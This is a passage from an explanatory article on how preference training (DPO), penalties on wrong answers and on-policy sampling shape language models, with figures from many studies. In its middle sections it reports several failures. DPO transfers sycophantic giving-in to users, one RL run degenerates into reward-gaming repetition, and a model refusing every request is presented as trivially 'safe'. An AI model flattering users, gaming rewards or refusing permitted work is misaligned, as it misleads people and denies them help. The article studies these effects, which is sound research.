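|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 sections | none | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | none | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of sections in the examples. Because the DPO pairs showed only that three sections were better than two, and not where to stop, DPO kept pushing the model to add sections until it made almost every word a heading.

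Effects on general ability were smaller. Geng and colleagues kept only the responses in a public preference dataset that came from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT on the preferred responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. Most of the gap between the methods therefore comes from the drop under SFT. In another test, training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's raised its average by 0.4 points. Reversing the labels lowered it by 0.7, so the gain depended on the order within each pair.

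DPO improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT more. This model had been through SFT but not preference training, and it averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks before DPO. Training it on preferred answers from a model that averaged only 45.8 and rejected answers from a still weaker one raised its average to 59.3. The best pair of small models, with Qwen 2.5 3B's answers preferred over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, raised it to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0.

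Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, where each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the true one. Suppose the student's vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the true vector, and the two teachers' have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would move the student away from the true vector. But the stronger teacher's vector minus the weaker one's has a component of +0.2 along the true direction. It also has a sideways component from the teachers' errors, which in high dimensions seldom lines up with the student's errors. The student improves if training stops before this sideways component builds up.

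*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, reports using the method. Its developers paired responses that no longer helped as demonstrations with even worse ones, which gave a useful training signal. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. SFT on solutions from a weak 7B model made Nemotron-8B worse, but DPO on those solutions paired with solutions from a 3B model improved it about as much as DPO on checked solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

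Lee and colleagues then varied which answers in a pair were correct. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training, 73.0% after training on pairs with a right answer preferred to a wrong one, and 71.9% after training on pairs with two wrong answers. Even pairs with the wrong answer preferred to the right one improved its score. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That doesn't fully explain why the reversed pairs helped, since solutions that reach wrong answers probably contain worse reasoning too. Some of the gain may come from DPO training itself, regardless of which answer is preferred.

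The absolute quality of the preferred response still matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that scores rose steadily as the preferred responses improved, but followed no clear trend as the rejected ones changed. Geng and colleagues found that widening the quality gap between the two responses helped only up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and that better preferred responses added little once they matched the student's level. In both studies, making the rejected response ever worse did not reliably improve results, but the findings differ on how much continuing to improve the preferred one helps.

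### Differences nobody intended

DPO learns from every consistent difference between preferred and rejected responses, including those that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how strong such a shortcut can be when one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the first model's responses and $p_r$ of the second's, a rule that looks only at that feature identifies the preferred response with probability

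$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, telling their answers apart by bullet points alone works 75% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the models would differ in the same way on those too.

The habits were strong. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. For one pair of models, a classifier using only formatting separated their mathematics answers perfectly. When Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on pairs from a pool of models with an AI judge, its average score rose by 4.8 percentage points. With pairs from two fixed models, it fell by 0.1 on average. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge helped three of four students, though much less than the judged data did. These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' finding that data from two small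 models could match judged data, including on the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The two studies used different students and different generating models, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

The differences between preferred and rejected responses can also pass on behaviour that no single pair displays. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. About half of the DPO data paired preferred responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase.

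Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model giving in to a mistaken objection. Preferred and rejected responses agreed with users about equally often, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made little difference. A developer reading the pairs one at a time would find nothing wrong. Training on pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from 23 models' responses raised the rate of giving in much less, probably because the preferred responses didn't all come from one highly sycophantic model.

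Model size can also be a poor guide to quality. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training a stronger student to prefer a 7B search model's answers over those of a related 3B model lowered the student's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't show whether either response is good. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Both functions also have the same optimal policy, so the difference doesn't affect the choice among responses. But a developer who wants to know whether the best available response is acceptable needs other information, such as a label of right or wrong.

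D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe how making the preferred response more probable may make a model worse if its usual answers are already better. For example, the preferred response might deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected one 6, and the model's usual answers 9. The researchers therefore propose Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which lets the developer choose whether each response becomes more or less probable. One version raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The other lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more.

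Judges also disagree, and the Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from unclear tasks or differing tastes in style. Suppose half the judges strongly want a short answer and half strongly want a long one. The model gives both answers the same score, just as it would if none of the judges had a preference.

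Finally, *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the scores of two items can be meaningfully compared only if a chain of comparisons connects them. A neural reward model can extend its scores to new responses that resemble those in its training data, but if no pair contrasts flattery with honesty, comparisons have the same problem with rare situations as demonstrations do.

### When the preferred response loses probability

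The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the log-probabilities go from −10 and −12 to −15 and −25, the gap grows from 2 to 10, but the preferred response becomes about 150 times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but sometimes it goes to much worse ones.

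They showed both outcomes by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, with most of the lost probability going to variants such as lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

The cancellation that makes matched pairs useful helps to explain this. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, a vector, and scores each possible next token by multiplying that vector with the token's own. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a toy example with two numbers per token, one for how negative the word is and one for how common it is, "No" might be (2, 1), "Never" (2, −1) and "Yes" (−2,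 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), which contains no negativity at all. A step in that direction adds 2 to the score of "No" and 4 to the score of "Yes". (A real step also adjusts the tokens' own vectors.)

The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and ranked refusals above compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so another model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make the model refuse.

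Their analysis predicts that displacement is worst when the model represents the two responses similarly. With $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, they measure similarity by

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way. Pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the preferred response's probability. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

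This may not contradict the advice to match pairs closely, because the two studies measured similarity differently. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues counted shared words and edits, while Razin and colleagues found that edit distance didn't predict displacement. An honest reply may share most of its words with a flattering one despite differing on the point at issue, and two refusals can mean the same thing in different words. A good pair probably differs in only one respect, which the model represents clearly.

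Displacement is a particular problem where few responses are correct, because when a correct solution loses probability, most of the alternatives that could gain it are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites displacement in connection with several findings that DPO tends to weaken mathematics and reasoning. Geng and colleagues' method did harm in two cases, one pairing the 72B Qwen model with the 32B version and the other pairing it with the 14B version. In both cases, they saw both responses lose probability. They suggest that the student was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

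Later methods mostly change how DPO treats the two responses. DPO-Positive, one of several methods reviewed in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), prevents the preferred response's probability from falling. Gradient-Gated DPO itself weakens the push against a rejected response that is already very improbable. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence from which DPO is derived. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, in experiments on models that handle images and text, ordinary DPO ended with an implicit reward of about +2 for preferred responses and −25 for rejected ones. Nearly all of this gap of 27 came from pushing the rejected responses down. ACPO, which constrains the two sides differently, reached almost the same gap, and its reward for preferred responses did not fall late in training as DPO's did.

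## What does penalising a model's own mistakes do?

DPO always combines a push against one response with a push towards another. In RL, a developer can penalise a model's wrong answers without rewarding its right ones. Because probabilities add up to one, any probability the penalised answer loses must go to other answers, so the effect of a penalty depends on which answers gain.

### One update with three answers

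Suppose a user asks a model to assess a dull poem, and the model can give only three answers. Answer A criticises the rhymes and has probability 0.2. Answer B calls the poem wonderful and has probability 0.5. Answer C criticises the imagery and has probability 0.3. A and C are honest, while B is flattery.

The model gives each answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A step of size one that raises B's log-probability adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to B's score and subtracts each other answer's probability from its score. Penalising B reverses the signs, so A's score rises by 0.2, B's falls by 0.5 and the third answer's rises by 0.3. Imitating A with a step of the same size raises A's score by 0.8, lowers B's by 0.5 and lowers the third answer's by 0.3.

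| | A (honest) | B (flattery) | C (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After penalising B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| After imitating A | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Both steps lower the flattering answer's probability by about the same amount and leave the two honest answers with a combined probability of nearly 0.7. But the penalty makes both honest answers more likely, whereas the demonstration also makes C less likely, though nobody objected to it. If C were a poor comment too, the demonstration would be the better choice.

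The penalty gives C more than A because C was already more likely. For any two answers $j$ and $k$ that escape the penalty, a step of size $\eta$ changes the ratio of their probabilities as follows:

$$\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_k} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\pi_j}{\pi_k}\; e^{\,\eta(\pi_j - \pi_k)}$$

When one answer is penalised, the likelier of any two remaining answers always gains on the other. This does no harm if the likely alternatives are good, but they may not be. Suppose the model hardly ever criticises a poem, so the honest answer has probability 0.01, while "wonderful" has 0.50 and "delightful" has 0.49. Penalising "wonderful" raises "delightful" to 0.72 and lowers the honest answer slightly, to 0.009. Imitating the honest answer would raise it to 0.043.

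Penalising both compliments whenever they occur helps the honest answer, A, on average, but very slowly. The average update per sampled answer points in the same direction as the update from imitating A, but is a hundredth of the size because A has a probability of one in a hundred.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested penalties on their own. They took RL on mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and split its loss in two:

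$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) trains only on the model's correct answers and makes them more likely. Negative sample reinforcement (NSR) trains only on its incorrect answers and makes them less likely.

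PSR and NSR produce the same average update when the samples come from the current policy. PSR in effect gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, while NSR gives them 0 and −1, so the rewards differ only by a constant. In the first poem example, the policy gives the flattering answer half the time, and penalising it changes the three scores by +0.10, −0.25 and +0.15 on average. Rewarding the honest answers whenever they occur gives the same averages.

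In practice the policy generates only a few answers to each prompt, and the methods then behave differently. Suppose the policy gives each of two correct answers a probability of 0.5. Rewarding whichever it generates first raises that answer's probability to 0.73 in one step of size one. That answer is then more likely to be generated again, and over many steps chance alone tends to concentrate the probability on one of the two. NSR makes no update on this prompt because there are no incorrect answers to penalise. GRPO makes none either, because every advantage is zero when all the answers are correct.

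Zhu and colleagues explain the difference at the level of tokens. If the policy has sampled token $y_t$ in a wrong answer, NSR changes the score $z_v$ of each token $v$ in proportion to

$$\Delta z_v \;\propto\; \begin{cases} -\,\pi_{y_t}\,(1-\pi_{y_t}) & \text{if } v = y_t \\ \;\;\;\pi_{y_t}\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y_t \end{cases}$$

PSR reverses the signs. The loss in the actual runs divides by the token's probability at the time of sampling, which removes the common factor $\pi_{y_t}$ and gives the same kind of step as in the poem example. A penalty of size one then lowers the score of a token with probability 0.99 by only 0.01, but that of a token with probability 0.3 by 0.7. Penalties on wrong answers therefore have little effect on grammar and stock phrases, to which the model assigns high probability, and act mainly on less probable tokens.

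The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained on the 7,500 problems in the training set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem. Zhu and colleagues measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts contributes 0.01 to the score at $k = 1$ but 0.92 at $k = 256$, so large values of $k$ show whether a model can still find solutions that it rarely produces. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, include AIME 2025, a harder competition:

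| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 4 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PSR (right answers only) | 74.1 | 81.6 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| NSR (wrong answers only) | 75.7 | 86.9 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 87.1 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

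NSR came within a point of PPO on MATH at $k = 1$, although no update rewarded a right answer. At $k = 256$ it matched the original model, while PPO and GRPO fell slightly below it. PSR improved the first attempt but narrowed the range of solutions. Its score first dropped below the original model's at $k = 4$ on MATH, $k = 8$ on AMC23, another competition, and $k = 16$ on AIME. The models' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread their probability, stayed near its original level under NSR and fell quickly under PSR, with PPO and GRPO in between.

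Some of these margins are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so NSR's lead over GRPO at $k = 256$ amounts to one problem. The PPO and GRPO runs also included a small KL penalty, which Zhu and colleagues left out of PSR and NSR because the results were better without it. The gap between PSR and NSR is much harder to dismiss, because those two runs differed only in which answers they used.

Qwen3-4B can either reason at length before it answers or skip the reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in the second mode. Its Pass@1 on MATH rose to 94.0 with NSR, which only penalises wrong answers, and to 93.9 with GRPO. PSR, which only rewards correct answers, brought no improvement. The original model already scores 94.5 when it reasons at length, so in this case the penalties brought out a skill the model already had.

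### Where penalties alone fail

Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably when NSR continued for hundreds of steps. Restoring the reward for right answers at a tenth of its usual weight prevented the decline. This mixture, shown in the last row of the table, gave the best results overall.

Nearly all of that evidence comes from Qwen models with a strong grounding in mathematics. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train on both right and wrong answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalties alone raised the reward, though less than DAPO did, and gave about the same Pass@32. A Qwen model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations got worse when trained on only right or only wrong answers, and improved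 consistently only when trained on both.

Qwen3-8B-Base had only been pretrained. With rewards alone, it began to guess answers without working them out, and its score fell sharply before recovering. With penalties alone, its score rose and fell without lasting progress, and its output eventually turned into garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that each penalty moves probability away from tokens the model was likely to produce. If nothing pulls the model back towards good answers, some of that probability ends up on irrelevant tokens.

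They also varied the relative weights of the two signals on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio mattered more than the absolute size of the weights. Doubling the weight on right answers had much the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones. The best validation results came from giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues favoured penalties more strongly, giving right answers one-tenth the weight, but in both studies models did better when training used both signals and weighted penalties more heavily than rewards.

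Wrong answers seem to help outside mathematics as well. *Aletheia* (2026) describes training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge computer programs. One method used right and wrong answers, only some of them freshly sampled from the current model. At every model size, it outperformed a method that used only right answers, all freshly sampled. The methods also differ in their share of fresh samples, but fresh samples generally helped in these experiments, so the wrong answers probably account for the advantage.

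The timing of penalties may matter too. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) concludes that the negative half of DPO mainly restrains the model early in training and affects its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs only later.

### Penalising the right step

When a solution's final answer is wrong, a check on that answer marks the whole solution as wrong, including any correct steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues studied what a model can learn from such solutions in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), before RL based on such checks became common. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned two 7B models on them. The fine-tuned models then attempted the same problems, producing both right and wrong solutions.

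Retraining the pretrained model with SFT on these correct solutions helped as much as doubling the number of synthetic problems. Adding more solutions eventually stopped helping, because a solution can reach the right answer despite an irrelevant or mistaken step, and SFT reinforces that step too. When Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into solutions that still ended correctly, the model trained on them did worse than the fine-tuned model that had supplied the solutions.

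DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions didn't help either. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents, so she still needs $5. A model might correctly work out that the grandparents gave $30, then leave out the parents' gift and answer $20. Penalising that whole solution also makes the correct line about the grandparents less likely.

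Setlur and colleagues therefore measured each step by what happened after it. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer when the model continues from the end of step $i$. The advantage of the step is the change it makes:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

If Betty's solution has an 80% chance of success after the line about the grandparents and a 10% chance after the line that omits the parents, the second line has an advantage of −0.7. The researchers estimated these chances by sampling continuations from every step of eight wrong solutions per problem. They cut each solution off at the first step with the lowest chance of success, then used the fragment as the rejected response in DPO and a correct solution as the preferred response.

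This method, per-step DPO, performed about as well as SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems. Setlur and colleagues also proved that an idealised version is equivalent to RL that weights each step by its advantage. The wrong solutions were therefore useful only after their errors had been located, which took a lot of extra sampling. GRPO skips this search and relies on averages, making a correct step more likely when it appears in a right answer and less likely when it appears in a wrong one.

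*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write plausible but wrong solutions, then used these as rejected responses in DPO for two Qwen models and a Llama model. The paper argues that models learn more from convincing errors than from arbitrary ones. This fits how penalties work mathematically, because a convincing error is one the model might make.

### The squeezing effect

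Penalising a response that the model would almost never give can do more harm than good. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A penalty of size one on the least likely answer lowers it to 0.01. It also lowers the middle answer to 0.18, although nobody penalised it, and raises the top answer to 0.81. The top answer gains 0.11, more than twice the penalised answer's original probability. Penalising the top answer instead changes the probabilities to 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06, so both alternatives become more likely.

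Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For a simple softmax classifier, they proved that the penalised option always loses probability and that the most likely of the other options always gains. What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution. They all gain equally if it is flat, but they tend to fall if one option dominates, and they fall further when the penalised option was unlikely to begin with. The softmax function itself causes this effect, whereas Razin and colleagues attribute likelihood displacement to how similarly the model represents the preferred and rejected responses. Both effects can occur in the same run.

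In DPO, the pairs often come from other models or from people, so the rejected response may be one that the model being trained would hardly ever write. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 such pairs with six small models and tracked the probabilities of many responses, including paraphrases and answers to other questions. Almost all of these responses became less likely, even the preferred ones. The probability shifted to the tokens that were already most likely at each position. In one run, the average log-probability of the sequence made up of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. This shift makes the model more likely to repeat the same phrases, which Ren and Sutherland suggest as an explanation for the repetitive text that sometimes follows preference training.

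Their remedy was to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when the penalties began. This made the model slightly worse at first, with its answers winning only 47% of comparisons against those of a model trained in the usual way. After four passes of DPO through the data, they won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. The test used one model with 1.8 billion parameters and excluded responses that had broken down completely.

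In models that handle images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the same problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but the reduction is often too small to prevent the damage.

RL runs less risk of this, because a policy seldom samples answers to which it assigns very low probability. Some risk remains, since a long answer usually contains a few unlikely tokens. Tang and colleagues varied the weight on different tokens in wrong answers and found that stronger penalties on likely tokens raised the model's entropy, while stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it, as the softmax calculation predicts. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the analysis to GRPO, notes that the effective size of GRPO's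 steps, unlike DPO's, varies from token to token.

### Are prohibitions better than preferences?

Results like Zhu and colleagues' have prompted Cheng (2026) to argue much more broadly, in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, that negative constraints are structurally superior to positive preferences for training models. What makes one response better than another depends on the user, the context and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. A model trained on comparisons therefore learns surface features associated with approval, such as agreeing with the user. In Cheng's view, a false statement or a broken format is simply wrong, and a judge can recognise it without weighing everything else. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of permitted responses without readmitting any that an earlier one ruled out, so with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining response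 is acceptable.

Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general law but no number of confirmations proves it. The paper presents no new experiments and relies on published results, including those from Zhu and colleagues and from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its answers according to written principles.

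The argument is strongest for errors that a program or a careful reader can check. For these errors, a label of "wrong" also provides an absolute standard, which comparisons lack. But the mathematics experiments don't show that penalties contain more information than rewards. With a right-or-wrong check and samples from the current policy, the two give the same update on average, and NSR's advantage comes from the effects of limited sampling. Constitutional AI is also mixed evidence, because the model trains on its revised answers, which are demonstrations.

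Adding a prohibition to a list of rules can only narrow the possible responses, but the same is not true of gradient updates. A penalty lowers a response's probability without removing it, and a later update can raise it again. A penalty can also make a different violation more likely. In one case, penalising "wonderful" raised the probability of "delightful" from 0.49 to 0.72. Even a perfect list of rules may allow unhelpful responses. For example, a model that answers every question with "I can't help with that" writes no malware, invents no citations and reveals no private data. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

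Learning that an answer is wrong gives a model more information when there are fewer alternatives. If a question has two equally likely answers, ruling one out identifies the other, which provides one bit of information. If it has a thousand equally likely answers and only one is right, ruling one out provides about 0.0014 bits, while seeing the right one provides about 10. Pretraining rules out most of the thousand in advance, which is why penalties can work well on problems that the model can already partly solve.

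In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show what happens without such a head start. They used RL to train models to produce a particular line from a film, rewarding only the complete line. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training and never did afterwards, so its failures alone did not teach it the line. This was ordinary RL rather than training on penalties alone, so it is only indirect evidence about Cheng's claim.

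Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit, with more for outputs that needed fewer edits to match the target line. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose to nearly 50%. The graded reward added comparative information by ranking some failures above others instead of marking them all simply as wrong.

Asking people what a model must not do, instead of which answer they prefer, doesn't remove the bias towards flattery unless they judge by a standard other than their own approval. Cheng blames comparisons for flattery, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. But a person who dislikes hearing that their poem is dull can mark the honest answer as wrong as easily as rank it second.

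Heavy penalties can also make doing almost nothing the best strategy. Suppose an inventive answer earns 0.6 but has an even chance of triggering a penalty of 0.85. Its average reward is 0.175, so a bland answer that reliably earns 0.3 beats it. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, had this kind of problem when they trained a model with only half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. They rewarded posts that resembled popular ones, usually with 0.1 to 0.8 points, and subtracted points for copying the prompt, repetition and lack of variety.

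In an early run, all eight posts in each batch became identical after about 100 steps, each little more than the article's title and a link. Because all eight earned the same reward, the model stopped learning. Krishnan and Evans added more penalties to restore variety, but the combined penalties outweighed the rewards. The model then began repeating familiar text, including its own instructions, even though they penalised copying. They cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and reworded the instructions. They suggest keeping the combined penalties to no more than half the typical reward, but this rule of thumb rests on informal observation of one very small model.

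## Is it the penalties, or practice on its own outputs, that helps?

Unlike SFT, GRPO penalises bad responses and trains the model on responses it wrote itself. Zhu and colleagues' experiments isolated the effect of the penalties, but every response in them came from the model being trained, so they can't show how much using the model's own responses contributed. The argument for training a learner on its own behaviour is older than chat assistants and comes from work on robots and games.

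### How an imitator's errors compound

A learner that imitates an expert driver sees only the situations that the expert gets into. If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no examples to follow, because the expert never drove there, and it is likely to make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the expert's situations, $T$ the number of steps in the task, and $J$ the expected total cost, where each step costs at most 1. Then the learner $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

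$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it that can go wrong. For example, suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and then gets every later step wrong. It makes about 5 mistakes on average in a task of 100 steps, and about 19 in one of 200. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

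Training the learner in the situations that it reaches itself gives a better bound:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road the expert can quickly steer back, so $u$ is small and the total cost grows only in proportion to $T$. On a cliff road one wrong turn may add cost at every remaining step. In that case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the total cost grows quadratically again.

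Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros. It uses no rewards or penalties, only expert demonstrations for situations that the learner's own actions led to.

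### Can a language model recover from a mistake?

Language models also generate each token from text they wrote themselves, whereas SFT trains them on text someone else wrote. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found that this mismatch makes errors accumulate and lowers the quality of generated text. They also found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts existing text, does not reflect this accumulation.

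Swamy and colleagues doubt that the classical argument carries over to language models. It depends on the learner being able to recover from a mistake, but a language model can only add tokens, not delete them. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can easily correct itself by adding "or rather, Canberra", but it can't do this if it has to return a single word to another program.

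In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how earlier errors affect later steps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, and on each turn the model had to add the number for a given word to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the model was making new mistakes and not just carrying old ones forward. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not, which suggests that a language model can recover if it can work the step out again.

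Even without recovery, the quadratic growth may be avoidable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the log-probability loss that SFT uses. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that the learner's shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $R$ the largest possible total reward. The length of the task enters only through $R$. If each step is worth up to one point, the shortfall grows in proportion to the length and not to its square. The SFT loss adds up over a whole response, so training limits the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in it. If 1% of 100-step responses contain a departure, the average loss is at most one point per response, however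 badly the model behaves afterwards.

Foster and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, asking the expert for corrections during training brings no general improvement. But the proof requires the learner to be able to match the expert exactly and to use the same parameters at every step. Language models reuse their parameters, but a small model can't match a much larger one. If the expert's behaviour varies, as human writing does, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. So theory gives a reason to train a model on its own outputs, but the strength of that reason depends on the task and the demonstrator.

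### Early evidence that both help

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues tested on-policy sampling and negative gradients separately and then together. They used both artificial problems with a known true reward and preference data for general assistants. To vary how on-policy the training was, they changed how many responses the model generated before it updated on them, because the last updates on a large batch use responses from an earlier version of the model.

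Penalties and fresh samples from the model both helped when the starting model seldom gave the best responses. In one task, the reward favoured the shortest possible response. Fresher samples shortened the responses faster, and DPO on a fixed dataset, which penalises the rejected responses, shortened them more than SFT on the preferred responses did. DPO on pairs freshly sampled from the model, which combines the two changes, did best. When the reward instead favoured responses of average length, which the model already tended to write, all the methods did about equally well.

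Tajwar and colleagues concluded that penalties and practice on the model's own outputs are complementary. Through sampling, the model finds responses worth learning from, and the negative gradient then moves probability faster. These experiments measured how well the model learned the new task. Later researchers studied what happens to the abilities it already had.

### Forgetting and distance from the base model

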